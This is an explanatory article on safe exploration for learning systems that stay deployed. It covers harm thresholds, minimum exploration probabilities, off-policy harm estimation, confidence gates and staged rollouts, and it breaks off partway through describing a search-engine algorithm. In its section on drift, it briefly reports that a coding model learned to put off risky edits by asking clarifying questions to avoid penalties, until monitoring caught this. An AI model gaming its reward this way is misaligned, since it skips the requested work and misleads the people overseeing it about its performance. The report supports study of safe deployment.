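# Guaranteeing that a deployed learned policy stays below a harm threshold while it keeps exploring

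## What is guaranteed, and why a deployed policy must keep exploring

Safe exploration is the part of machine learning concerned with limiting the harm from systems that must try uncertain actions in order to learn. The problem arises wherever a system keeps learning after people have begun to rely on it, such as a recommendation service, a warehouse robot or a hospital's question-answering assistant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed safe exploration among five practical research problems and acknowledged a sizable earlier literature. According to the paper, learning agents sometimes have to take actions that do not seem best on current information and whose consequences they understand poorly. Common methods choose these actions at random or treat unexplored actions optimistically, so they make no attempt to avoid dangerous ones. Later schemes specify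 a numerical limit on harm and a probability that the limit holds.

### Terms and a running example

A *policy* is a rule, possibly a random one, that chooses an *action* in each situation. For example, an assistant that answers questions from the public might have two policies. The first is a *trusted policy*. The operator knows from long use that 1% of its answers are harmful. The second is a newly trained model that may be more useful, but nobody knows how often its answers are harmful.

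A *harmful outcome* is a single result that meets the operator's stated criterion for harm, such as a wrong dosage. A policy's *harm rate* is the probability of a harmful outcome under that policy, or the fraction that the operator has observed. The assistant's operator accepts a harm rate of at most 5%, which is the *harm threshold*, τ. A policy's *margin* is how far its harm rate is below τ, which is four percentage points for the trusted policy. The *exploration floor*, ε, is the minimum probability with which the deployed policy must take each action the operator is studying. With ε = 0.1, each question has at least a 10% chance of going to the new model.

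*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual mathematical form of the problem. Every action has a reward and a cost, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays within a threshold. If a harmful answer costs 1 and any other answer costs 0, the expected cost of one answer is the harm rate and the threshold is τ. The survey distinguishes limits on expected cost from instantaneous limits, which must hold at every step, such as a minimum distance between a self-driving car and any obstacle. A 5% threshold on expected cost allows an average of five harmful answers in a hundred, so it suits only harms that an operator can accept in small numbers.

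Safe exploration requires every intermediate policy to be safe, not just the final one (*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, 2026).

### Why exploration cannot simply stop

The operator could avoid all risk from the new model by never using it. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) studies a similar learner, the greedy algorithm, which always takes the action that looks best on past results. Suppose it starts by trying each action once. If the best action fails on that trial while a worse one succeeds, the algorithm never takes the best action again. In the running example, the algorithm would never use the new model again after one unlucky answer, even if the model's true harm rate were half that of the trusted policy.

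More data does not necessarily correct the mistake. Slivkins and colleagues trace the failure to a "decoy", an alternative description of the rewards that is correct about a worse action but wrongly makes it the best one. The results of taking that action therefore fit the decoy, however often the algorithm takes it. With some positive probability, which can be very small, the algorithm keeps taking the worse action forever.

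The same authors give reasons to be wary of exploration. It can be wasteful and risky for the current user, while most of the benefit goes to future users, which some people may consider unfair. Some problems also don't need it. Where rewards follow a linear rule and users' situations differ enough from one another, the greedy algorithm succeeds because that variety provides the information that would otherwise have to come from deliberate trials. Without such variety, Slivkins and colleagues found that the greedy algorithm commonly fails.

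A second reason to keep exploring is *drift*, a change over time in users, environment or policy that alters the harm rate. Some deployed policies change very fast. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its coding model Composer on users' responses. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an undated company account by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. A harm rate measured last week then describes a policy that is no longer in use. Retraining can also change a policy in unintended ways. At one point Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it had not written. Staff caught this through monitoring and changed the reward. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes the general difficulty that an agent must control a change in risk caused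 by the change in its own policy.

Imitating past successes can replace exploration only if those successes are already close to the best possible, because a policy that only copies trusted answers cannot find better ones. *Learning while Deploying*, a research page from the robotics company AGIBOT, notes that robots at work also produce failed attempts, partial progress, recoveries and human interventions. Training only on successful demonstrations discards these. Amodei and colleagues were more hopeful, writing that a learner may be able to avoid exploration altogether where experts can demonstrate near-optimal behaviour. If the learner still has more to learn, the demonstrations can provide a baseline policy, and exploration need not go far from it.

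### Estimating one policy's harm from another policy's records

A deployed policy's records contain no outcomes for actions it never takes. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) gives the example of online advertising auctions, where the highest bidder always wins, so the records don't show how users would have reacted to the losing advertisements. Recommendation services, by contrast, often make some of their choices at random, which gives most items some chance of being shown.

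With such a floor in place, the operator can estimate the harm rate of a policy that has never run. The tool is the *importance weight*, the probability of an action under one policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced the data. Write π₀(a) for the probability that the deployed policy takes action a, π(a) for the probability under a candidate policy, and h(a) for the harm rate of the action. Count each harmful outcome not as 1 but as π(a)/π₀(a). The expected count per answer is then

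Σₐ π₀(a) · [π(a)/π₀(a)] · h(a) = Σₐ π(a) · h(a).

The deployed policy's probabilities cancel, and the right-hand side is the harm rate of the candidate.

Suppose that the assistant sends 90% of questions to the trusted policy and 10% to the new model, and that the operator wants to know what an even split would do. Suppose also that the new model's harm rate is 8%, which the operator does not know. Ten thousand answers would typically give these counts:

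| Way of answering | Answers | Harmful | Importance weight | Weighted harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 9,000 | 90 | 0.5 / 0.9 ≈ 0.56 | 50 |
| New | 1,000 | 80 | 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 | 400 |

The weighted total is 450 in 10,000, or 4.5%. A direct calculation agrees: half of 1% plus half of 8% is 4.5%.

If the exploration floor is zero, the records hold 10,000 trusted answers, about 100 of them harmful, each with a weight of 0.5. The estimate for the even split is then 0.5%, which makes it look twice as safe as the trusted policy. Natsubori, Ushiku and Saito (2026), in *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, show that this error equals the probability that the candidate gives to never-tried actions, multiplied by the average outcome of those actions. In the example it is 0.5 × 8%, or four percentage points. The method in effect counts an untried action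 as harmless, which is the most dangerous assumption it could make. The identity therefore requires common support, meaning that the deployed policy must give a positive probability to any action the candidate might take. An exploration floor ensures this for the actions it covers, but a low floor allows large weights, which make the estimate noisy and increase the amount of data needed.

Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026) note in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* that the identity also requires the outcome in one situation to depend only on the action taken there, which may not hold on social platforms, where users affect one another. They also point out that a company may not know which candidates it will want to evaluate, so its records should cover many actions, but collecting those records means trying the actions on real users.

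Some researchers try to do without a floor. Natsubori and colleagues use records from other hospitals or countries that tried the missing action. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the natural randomness of users' clicks. Such methods replace the floor with an assumption, such as that similar hospitals share part of a treatment's effect. This is a drawback when estimating harm, because the operator chooses the floor and knows it exactly but would have to judge how similar two hospitals are.

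### Acting and checking

Researchers use the word "exploration" for two activities. The first is taking uncertain actions, as when the assistant sends a user an answer from the new model and the operator sees what follows. The exploration floor ε governs this activity. The second is checking outputs at random. The assistant can draft an answer with the new model, pass the draft to an inspector, and send the user the trusted answer instead. The *check rate*, q, is the probability that somebody inspects an output for harm, whether or not the assistant releases it.

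*Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) gives the example of a language model whose outputs pass through a safety classifier. The system releases an answer if its risk score is low enough and otherwise sends a default response. To set the cut-off, the operator has to check some answers and label them "harmful" or "not harmful", which costs money. The method lets the probability of a check vary from case to case but never fall below a minimum, and it divides each harm found by the probability of the check that found it. If the operator checks one answer in ten, each harmful answer found counts as ten. This is the importance-weight identity again, with "check" and "do not check" as the two actions.

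Acting exposes users to the new model, while checking withheld drafts takes only inspectors' time. But an inspector can find only the harm that is visible in the draft. If patients tend to misread a well-written answer, the problem will appear only once the answer is released.

### Four kinds of guarantee

A *certificate* is a statement that the harm rate is below the threshold, and it is wrong with probability at most δ if its assumptions hold. Operators and researchers use "below 5%" to mean several different guarantees.

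The most familiar guarantee is for one fixed sample. The operator labels, say, 500 answers and sets the policy once, and with probability at least 1 − δ that policy's harm rate is at most τ. This guarantee does not cover an operator who keeps labelling and adjusts the policy after every batch.

A weaker guarantee holds on average over repeated deployments. If many hospitals each set up the assistant with their own sample, the average of their harm rates is at most τ, but any single hospital's rate may be well above it. *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control* (Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro, 2026) reports that with 500 labelled examples and a 10% target, there is a 48% chance of drawing a sample that leaves the true error rate above the target.

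The third promise is that, over a single deployment, the long-run fraction of harmful outcomes approaches τ or stays below it as the number of answers grows. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) achieves this for prediction errors with a simple rule. The system becomes a little more cautious after each error and a little less cautious after each success. The result needs no assumption about how the data arise, so it holds under drift, but it is weak early in the deployment. With the step size from the paper's experiments, 0.005, and both the target and the starting setting at 5%, the gap between the observed error rate and the target is at most 191/T after T outcomes. The observed rate could therefore be as high as 24% after 1,000 outcomes and 6.9% after 10,000.

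The strongest guarantee is *anytime-valid*, meaning that with probability at least 1 − δ, the harm rate never exceeds τ during this deployment. The operator can therefore look at the data and stop whenever they like. Xu and colleagues obtain this guarantee with e-processes, which are running scores that seldom grow large while the policy is unsafe. Repeating a fixed-sample method does not make it anytime-valid. Hultberg and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, an operator who reapplies a fixed-sample correction as the data grow will exceed the target infinitely often.

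Hultberg and colleagues compare formulas for how many errors the sample may contain under different guarantees. The operator picks the least cautious setting that stays within the limit, and stronger guarantees have lower limits. For 500 examples, a 10% target and δ = 10%, the limit is 49 errors for a guarantee on average over deployments, 32 for a fixed-sample guarantee and 26 for an anytime-valid guarantee. Under the anytime-valid rule, the operator also cannot pick any informative setting before the 53rd example.

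Whether the extra caution is worth paying for depends on what the operator has promised to others. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, describe a hospital assistant under a contract that caps flagged answers at 5% of all released answers, on this hospital's own stream, with continuous evaluation. Data rules forbid pooling with other hospitals, so an average over deployments is of no use. A long-run average fails too, as a short record shows:

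| Answers | Harmful | Rate in this stretch | Rate since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 101–600 | 10 | 2% | 5% |
| 601–1,000 | 8 | 2% | 3.8% |

By the thousandth answer, the average harm rate is well within the cap. Yet the hospital was over the cap for most of the first 600 answers, and the first hundred patients faced four times the agreed rate. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since a policy with a true harm rate of 5% would produce 20 or more harmful answers in 100 only about once in ten million tries. Khosravi and Huo count such a cluster as a breach even if the harm rate later falls.

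Even an anytime-valid certificate does not strictly satisfy such a contract. If the first answer is harmful, the observed rate is 100%, whatever the true rate. Khosravi and Huo therefore prove a bound that lets the observed rate exceed τ by an amount that shrinks as more answers are released.

### Counting excess harm without cancellation

A *violation* is a stretch of operation in which the harm rate is above the threshold. To compare schemes, researchers add up how far above it goes, and the way they add matters. Write hₜ for the harm rate of the policy in use at answer t. The simple sum Σ (hₜ − τ) lets quiet periods pay for bad ones. If the rates in the table were the true harm rates, the first hundred answers would contribute 100 × 15% = 15 harmful answers too many, and the other 900 would contribute 900 × 3% = 27 too few. The total is −12, which looks like a clean record. *Excess harm*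 counts only the amount above the threshold:

Σ max(hₜ − τ, 0),

which gives 15.

*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) makes the same point with a policy that alternates between slightly above and slightly below its limit. The simple sum always stays near zero, although the policy breaks the limit half the time. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) remarks that driving overly safely in the next episode does not make up for having crashed the vehicle into a wall. It also explains how the problem can arise in practice. A popular family of algorithms, called primal-dual, penalises harm, raising the penalty while the policy is over the limit and lowering it while the policy is under. This can make the policy swing back and forth across the limit, as researchers have observed.

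The stricter count still averages harm across the people using the system at the time. Suppose the assistant's harm rate is 2% for adults and 14% for children, and a quarter of its users are children. The overall rate is then exactly at the 5% threshold, so the excess harm is zero, even though every child faces almost three times the threshold. Pandit and colleagues therefore also analyse a version in which the limit must hold in every situation separately.

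## How a minimum exploration probability limits how safe a policy can be

An exploration floor sends some users to an action that the operator does not yet trust, so it puts a lower limit on the harm rate. Suppose the assistant uses the new model with probability ε and the trusted policy otherwise. If the trusted policy's harm rate is h₀ and the new model's is h₁, the assistant's harm rate is

(1 − ε)h₀ + εh₁ = h₀ + ε(h₁ − h₀).

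When the new model is above the threshold, the assistant as a whole stays within it only if

ε ≤ (τ − h₀) / (h₁ − h₀).

The numerator is the trusted policy's margin, and the denominator is the average extra harm per use of the new model. If h₁ is at or below τ, any ε keeps harm within the threshold.

The operator does not know h₁ in advance and has to insert the highest value that the evidence leaves open. With h₀ = 1% and τ = 5%, the limits are:

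| Highest plausible h₁ | Largest ε |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 10.3% |
| 20% | 21.1% |
| 9% | 50% |
| 5% or less | no limit |

An operator who knows nothing about the new model can therefore send it about one question in 25. With evidence that its harm rate is at most 9%, the operator can send it half of the questions.

*Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) mentions a special case of the first row. The paper defines a person as harmed if treatment leaves them worse off than no treatment would have. Withholding treatment then harms nobody, so h₀ is zero and the formula gives ε = τ. Treating each person with probability τ keeps the harm rate within the threshold whatever the treatment does. The paper calls this policy trivial and clearly suboptimal, because hardly anyone receives a treatment that might help most people.

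The formula also shows why safe exploration needs a trusted policy whose harm is strictly below the threshold. If h₀ equals τ, the largest floor for a riskier action is zero. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that, with high probability, every policy their learner runs stays within its limits, provided the learner starts with a policy strictly inside those limits. Without one, it has to search for a safe policy first, and the guarantee weakens to a fixed limit on total violation.

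### Several actions

Now suppose the operator is studying K actions and each needs a floor of ε. The safest policy gives every action exactly ε and the rest of the probability to the least harmful action. Its harm rate is

h_min + ε Σₐ (hₐ − h_min),

where hₐ is the harm rate of action a and h_min is the lowest of these rates. Take five actions with harm rates of 1%, 2%, 4%, 10% and 33%. The differences from the lowest rate add up to 45 percentage points. A floor of 2% therefore gives a harm rate of 1 + 0.02 × 45 = 1.9%, and a floor of 10% gives 5.5%, which is over the threshold. The largest floor that keeps the harm rate at 5% is 4/45, or about 8.9%.

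One action accounts for 32 of those 45 points. If the operator stops studying it, even choosing the other four equally often gives a harm rate of only 4.25%. But the operator can leave it out only after learning which action it is. If four of the five actions are untested and each could be harmful every time, the 4% from the table has to be divided among them, so each gets a minimum probability of about 1%.

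### A lower floor slows harm and learning together

A lower floor reduces the harm rate, but it doesn't reduce the harm done in collecting a given amount of data. To observe the new model m times, the assistant has to answer about m/ε questions. Each answer adds ε(h₁ − h₀) to the expected number of harmful outcomes. The total is

(m/ε) × ε(h₁ − h₀) = m(h₁ − h₀),

and ε has dropped out. If the new model's harm rate is 8%, a thousand observations cost about 70 extra harmful answers at any floor:

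| ε | Harm rate | Answers needed | Extra harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5% | 2,000 | 70 |
| 10% | 1.7% | 10,000 | 70 |
| 1% | 1.07% | 100,000 | 70 |

A low floor still has an advantage when harm takes time to appear. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 questions a week and patients report bad advice a week later. By the time the first reports arrive, the new model has answered 5,000 questions at a floor of 50% and 100 at a floor of 1%. But data collected slowly can go out of date. If the operator retrains the model every week, a 1% floor yields only 100 observations of each version.

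A threshold on the harm rate doesn't limit total harm either. Jin and Egami note that if the harm rate is at most τ, the expected number of people harmed among m is at most mτ, which is 50,000 for a million people and a 5% threshold. To reduce the total, the operator must either learn from fewer risky observations or make each observation less harmful.

### Rare disasters under a constant floor

The harm rate is a poor measure for a harm that must not happen even once. Suppose the policy takes some action 1% of the time, and each use has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. This adds one in a million to the harm rate, far too little to matter against a 5% threshold. Over a million steps, however, the chance of at least one disaster is

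1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

Cutting the floor to 0.1% lowers the chance to about 10% over a million steps, but the chance rises to 63% by ten million. Under any constant floor, it approaches 100% as the number of steps grows, so harms of this kind need protection other than a limit on the rate.

### Restricting the floor or letting it shrink

The operator can ease the constraint by applying the floor only to actions already certified as having harm rates below τ. Any mixture of these actions also has a harm rate below τ, so the feasibility limit disappears. In the five-action example, the operator could split the questions evenly among the actions with harm rates of 1%, 2% and 4%, for an overall rate of 2.3%.

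The operator then needs a way to certify further actions without trying them. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) does this for states (the situations an agent can move into). The agent starts in a set of states known to be safe, and the method assumes that safety changes only gradually between neighbouring states. It certifies a new state if a pessimistic estimate of a nearby state's safety, minus the largest drop possible over that distance, still meets the safety limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, every state the agent ever enters is safe. However, uncertified actions have no minimum exploration probability, so importance weights cannot estimate their harm.

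Another option is to explore less over time. The table below compares a constant floor with two floors that fall as the number of answers so far, t, increases. It uses the same 1-in-10,000 chance of disaster at each try.

| Floor at answer t | Tries in the first million answers | Chance of a disaster | Further answers needed for 1,000 more tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 63% | 100,000 |
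| 1/√t | about 2,000 | 18% | 1.25 million |
| 1/t | about 14 | 0.1% | out of reach |

The last column shows the disadvantage of a shrinking floor. If drift changes the action's harm rate after the millionth answer, an operator with a floor of 1/√t needs more than twelve times as long to measure the change as one with a constant 1% floor. The estimates also become noisier, since at a floor of 0.1% a single harmful outcome can count as 1,000. A shrinking floor therefore suits a stable environment, where early data stay valid. How fast the floor should shrink also depends on the reward at stake. *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bounds the reward lost over T rounds at order T^(2/3) with forced exploration and √T without it, under different assumptions about how informative the data are.

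Mukherjee, Hanna and Nowak (2024), in *SaVeR*, limit forced exploration to the beginning of a run. Their aim is to estimate the value of a new policy as accurately as possible. The constraint is that the total safety score so far, where higher is better, must stay above a set fraction of what the trusted policy would have earned. Before each episode, which is one complete run of the task, the method checks a pessimistic estimate of the balance:

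- If the balance is negative, it runs the trusted policy.
- If the balance is not negative and the run is still in its first √N episodes out of N, it explores broadly to learn which actions are safe.
- Otherwise, it takes the actions that most improve the estimate.

In a run of a million episodes, at most 1,000 (0.1%) are forced exploration. In simulations, SaVeR reduced the estimation error faster than the alternatives while meeting the constraint. Mukherjee and colleagues also prove that in some environments no safe method can collect the data efficiently, even if it knows in advance how noisy each action's results are.

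Like the simple sum in the previous section, a running balance can let safe episodes offset a later stretch of episodes that are each over the limit. An operator who has promised a limit on excess harm could not use such a rule unchanged.

### Choosing where to explore

The methods described so far take the number of observations as given. Other researchers choose the exploration probabilities to try to learn more from each observation.

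Zhu and Kveton (2021) show in *Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* that the usual practice of following the trusted policy most of the time and otherwise picking an action at random is generally not the best use of the safety margin. They maximize the exploration floor, which is the smallest action probability, while requiring the data-collecting policy to earn at least a given fraction of the trusted policy's expected reward.

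Suppose a policy must earn at least a given fraction of the trusted policy's expected reward. If the operator knows only that rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy must keep at least that fraction of the probability the trusted policy gives each action. Otherwise it would violate the constraint if an action it had cut too far were the only one with any reward. Only the remaining probability is free for exploration. For example, suppose a harmless answer earns 1, a harmful one earns 0, and the operator doesn't know which answers are harmful. If the trusted policy earns 0.99 on average and the threshold requires 0.95, the new policy must keep about 96% of each trusted probability, which leaves about 4% for exploration.

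What matters next is how to spend the free share. Zhu and Kveton use "water-filling", which raises the lowest probability until it meets the next lowest, then raises both together, and so on until the free share runs out. In their example there are three actions and the policy must keep 80% of the trusted policy's reward:

| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 10% | 30% | 60% |
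| 80% trusted, 20% random | 14.7% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| 55% trusted, 45% random | 20.5% | 31.5% | 48% |
| Water-filling | 26% | 26% | 48% |

The third row has as much random choice as the constraint permits, but water-filling still achieves a higher floor, 26% against 20.5%, with the same worst-case guarantee. Under Zhu and Kveton's error bound for a single policy, the data needed is inversely proportional to the square of the floor, so the higher floor requires about 38% less data.

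Prior knowledge helps more. In another example, the trusted policy takes one of two actions 80% of the time, and the new policy must keep 90% of its reward. Plain mixing gives a floor of 23%. If earlier data suggest that the frequent action is about twice as rewarding as the other, the optimised policy has a floor of 33%. If they suggest the reverse, the trusted policy is mostly taking the worse action, so the optimised policy can take each action 50% of the time.

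Zhu and Kveton also ran experiments on 50 randomly generated problems with 100 actions each. Plain mixing always met the safety constraint but left the most uncertainty. A design that ignored safety left the least uncertainty but often broke the constraint. The safe design met the constraint and, when the constraint was loose, left almost as little uncertainty as the design that ignored safety. Results were similar on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, where choosing an image of one particular digit earned the reward. If 100 actions are unrelated, each has to be tried separately, and no policy can give all of them more than a 1% probability. These experiments avoided that problem by assuming that reward is a linear function of an action's features, so that trying one action also gives information about similar ones.

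A high floor for every action is useful when the operator does not know which policies will need evaluation later. When there is only one candidate, Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, find that exploration can be more selective. Their objective is the smallest variance in the estimated difference between the candidate and the trusted policy, and their constraint is again a fraction of the trusted policy's value. They give an example with three actions:

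| Policy | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Candidate | 10% | 40% | 50% |

Both policies take action 3 equally often, so its reward doesn't affect the difference between them. Without a safety constraint, the best policy for collecting data never takes action 3 and splits its choices evenly between the other two. If all three actions have equally large and equally noisy rewards, an ordinary A/B test, which sends half of the users to each policy, needs twice as much data as this policy to reach the same accuracy.

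If the policy must keep at least 80% of the probability that the trusted policy gives each action, the best choice is to put the remaining 20% on action 2. Actions 1, 2 and 3 then have probabilities of 32%, 28% and 40%. Using the candidate policy 20% of the time instead gives 34%, 16% and 50%, and needs about 37% more data.

Wan and colleagues tested their method over 2,000 simulated runs, including problems with ten actions and 500 observations. Its losses from violating the safety constraint were negligible. It was more accurate than plain mixing and the Zhu–Kveton design, and more likely to detect a candidate that was better. A/B tests and uniform exploration were slightly more accurate when the constraint was very tight, but only because they violated it.

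Both designs can use prior data to offset higher risk in one kind of situation with lower risk in another, so an assistant could do most of its risky exploration on children's questions and still meet the overall limit. Applying the limit to each situation separately prevents this but leaves less room to explore.

Chen, Liu and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Off-Policy Evaluation with Safety Constraint for Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much harm such a design can avoid. Their method, SCOPE, uses past data to choose the data-collecting policy with the lowest variance, subject to a limit on expected harm (which the paper calls "cost"). This harm must not exceed that of the candidate policy by more than a set percentage, which was zero in the experiments. In a simulated grid world, SCOPE evaluated the candidate as accurately with 425 units of harm as running the candidate itself did with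 1,000. An earlier method that reduced variance without a safety constraint needed 880, because each of its runs caused about 60% more harm than a run of the candidate. On five simulated robot tasks, SCOPE reduced harm by between 25% and 57%.

However, SCOPE limits harm only relative to the candidate. If the candidate's harm rate is 8%, a policy that is no worse can still exceed a 5% threshold. Chen and colleagues chose a relative limit because there may be no policy that satisfies an absolute one. SCOPE also depends on good records. When there are very few, Chen and colleagues recommend running the candidate itself, which means accepting whatever harm it does if the model is untested.

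### Enlarging exposure in stages

Technology companies often introduce a new version to a small share of users and enlarge the share if nothing goes wrong. Apple's App Store can spread an update over seven days on a fixed schedule. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule with an algorithm that sets each stage based on the results so far. The algorithm tries to reach an even split between the old and new versions as fast as possible, while keeping the probability that the release exhausts its budget for total harm to at most δ.

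The algorithm divides δ, the allowed chance of exhausting the budget, among the stages. With ten stages and δ = 5%, each stage may have about a 0.5% chance of exhausting the budget. Before each stage, the algorithm uses the earlier results to predict how much harm the new version would do to groups of different sizes. It then picks the largest group that keeps the chance of exhausting the remaining budget within the stage's allowance. If even the smallest group is too risky, nobody receives the new version in that stage. The operator can also hold back part of the budget for later, which in simulations sped up the release of a version that was harmful at first and then improved.

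In 5,000 simulated releases of ten stages with 500 users each, the budget ran out about 1.2% of the time, below the 5% allowed. The 5% limit held for several distributions of outcomes, including some that did not fit the algorithm's statistical model. It failed when the new version grew steadily worse from stage to stage, because the algorithm predicts the next stage from the previous ones. A model that its operator keeps retraining could deteriorate this way. The researchers also simulated individual users from summary statistics of a six-stage release at LinkedIn. LinkedIn's actual schedule was roughly consistent with one of the algorithm's schedules, although the company's staff had not worked to a specific budget.

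The budget counts the net effect on users, so benefits to some can offset harm to others. Jin and Egami describe a treatment that helps 60% of people and harms the other 40% by the same amount. The treatment is an improvement on average, so it would tend to add to the budget instead of using it up. An operator who wants to limit harmful outcomes would have to count only the harmful outcomes.

A budget for harmful outcomes limits their total directly. If the operator accepts 70 extra harmful answers and the new model's harm rate is 8%, the budget allows about 1,000 observations of the new model. At a minimum exploration probability of 1%, it runs out after about 100,000 questions. The operator must then stop sending questions to the new model and can no longer detect a change in its harm rate from its outcomes. No fixed budget can therefore support a permanent minimum probability for an action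 that is more harmful than the trusted one. To keep the minimum, the operator has to state the limit as a rate, which lets the total harm grow for as long as the assistant is in use.

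## Estimating a new policy's harm rate before it is deployed

With a pre-deployment gate, the operator collects data while the current policy is still in use, computes an upper confidence bound on the new policy's harm rate, and deploys the new policy only if the bound is below the harm threshold τ. The bound has a probability of at most δ of falling below the true harm rate, so a new policy whose harm rate exceeds τ has at most that probability of passing.

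*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) gives an algorithm for checking a new policy before deployment. The user chooses a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. The paper measures performance by reward, and the user can define reward to measure harm. If a harmless answer gets a reward of 1 and a harmful one gets 0, an expected reward of at least 0.95 per answer means a harm rate of at most 5%.

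### Counting harmful outcomes

The simplest evidence comes from trying the candidate on n questions and counting the harmful answers. Suppose there are none. If the candidate's harm rate were τ, the chance of such a clean record would be (1 − τ)ⁿ, and a higher harm rate would make it even less likely. The operator needs enough trials to bring this chance down to δ:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − τ).

With δ = 5%, this comes to about 3/τ trials:

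| Threshold τ | Trials without harm | Answers needed if 5% show the new behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 1,180 |
| 1% | 299 | 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59,900 |

The last column divides the number of trials by ε = 5% to give the number of live answers needed when the new model handles only that share of them. Inspecting withheld drafts avoids the wait for that many live answers, at least for harm that is visible in a draft.

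A smaller δ requires comparatively few extra trials. Cutting it from 5% to 0.5% raises the first figure from 59 to 104. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that the questions resemble those the candidate will face in use.

The 59-trial test is the shortest possible for a 5% threshold, and it rejects many acceptable candidates, because a single harmful answer is enough to fail. Longer tests can allow some harmful answers at the same δ:

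| Trials | Harmful answers allowed | Chance of passing at a 1% harm rate | Chance of passing at a 3% harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 17% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 28% |
| 336 | 10 | over 99% | 57% |
| 650 | 23 | over 99% | 82% |

The number of trials an operator needs therefore depends on τ and on how far the candidate's harm rate is below it. A candidate with a 3% harm rate needs about eleven times the minimum number of trials to have a good chance of passing.

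The probability that a candidate is unsafe once it has passed can be much higher than δ. Suppose that 19 out of 20 candidates have a harm rate of 6% and the rest have a rate of 3%. A 6% candidate passes the 59-trial test only 2.6% of the time, which is well below δ. But these candidates are so common that they make up about three-quarters of those that pass. An operator who mostly tests unsafe candidates should choose a smaller δ or a longer test.

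### Reusing another policy's records

Importance weights make it possible to evaluate many candidate policies from one set of records, instead of running a separate trial for each. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) shows how to turn such records into a confidence bound on a policy's performance.

Large weights can make the estimate noisy. If the deployed policy takes an action with probability ε and the candidate always takes it, the weight is 1/ε. If the floor on ε is 5%, each harmful outcome from that action can count as 20, while every other answer counts as zero, so a few chance events can change the estimate substantially.

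The earlier estimate of 4.5% for an even split between the trusted policy and the new model has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, so an approximate 95% upper bound is 5.2%. The gate would therefore reject the even split, even though it satisfies the 5% threshold.

How much data the gate needs depends heavily on the inequality behind the bound. Write h for the candidate's true harm rate and m = τ − h for its margin. *Hoeffding's inequality* uses only the range of the weighted outcomes, which here is 0 to 1/ε. Its bound is as narrow as the margin after

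n = (1/ε)² ln(1/δ) / (2m²)

rounds. *Bernstein's inequality* also uses their variance, V, and requires

n = 2 ln(1/δ) · (V + m/(3ε)) / m².

The variance is small because harm is rare. No weight exceeds 1/ε, so V is at most h/ε. For a harm rate of 3% and a floor of 5%, that is 0.6. Hoeffding's inequality has to allow for the worst variance that the range permits, which is 100 and would arise if half of all outcomes counted as 20. With τ = 5% and δ = 5%, the results are:

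| Exploration floor | Rounds needed, Hoeffding | Rounds needed, Bernstein |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.5 million | 11,000 |
| 1% | 37 million | 55,000 |

Lowering the floor by a factor of five multiplies Hoeffding's figure by 25 and Bernstein's by five.

Both figures assume independent rounds, correctly recorded probabilities and a candidate that always takes an action at the floor. A candidate that resembles the deployed policy has smaller weights and needs less data. At these sample sizes the candidate has only about an even chance of passing, because it passes only if the estimate is at or below the true harm rate of 3%. The Bernstein figure also assumes that the operator knows the limit on the variance, but that limit depends on the harm rate the operator is trying to estimate.

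For this candidate, direct counting needs less data. The 336-trial test gives slightly better than even odds and takes about 6,700 rounds at a 5% floor. Importance weighting is worth the extra data when candidates mix actions or choose different actions for different users.

### A gate that runs during learning

Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020), in *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, built an early gate of this kind for search engines, where an action is a ranked list of documents and the reward comes from users' clicks. Their Safe Exploration Algorithm (SEA) starts with the existing ranking system as the deployed policy and repeats four steps:

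1. The deployed policy answers a query. SEA records the query, the action, its probability and the reward.
2. SEA adjusts a second, hidden policy to favour actions that earned a reward, with more weight on actions that the deployed policy rarely takes.
3. From all the records so far, SEA computes a lower confidence bound on the hidden policy's reward and an upper confidence bound on the deployed policy's reward.
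4. If the lower bound is at least as high as the upper bound, the hidden policy replaces the deployed one and begins to show users new rankings. Otherwise nothing changes for users.

SEA estimates the variance from the records. After t rounds, its bounds lie this far from the estimate:

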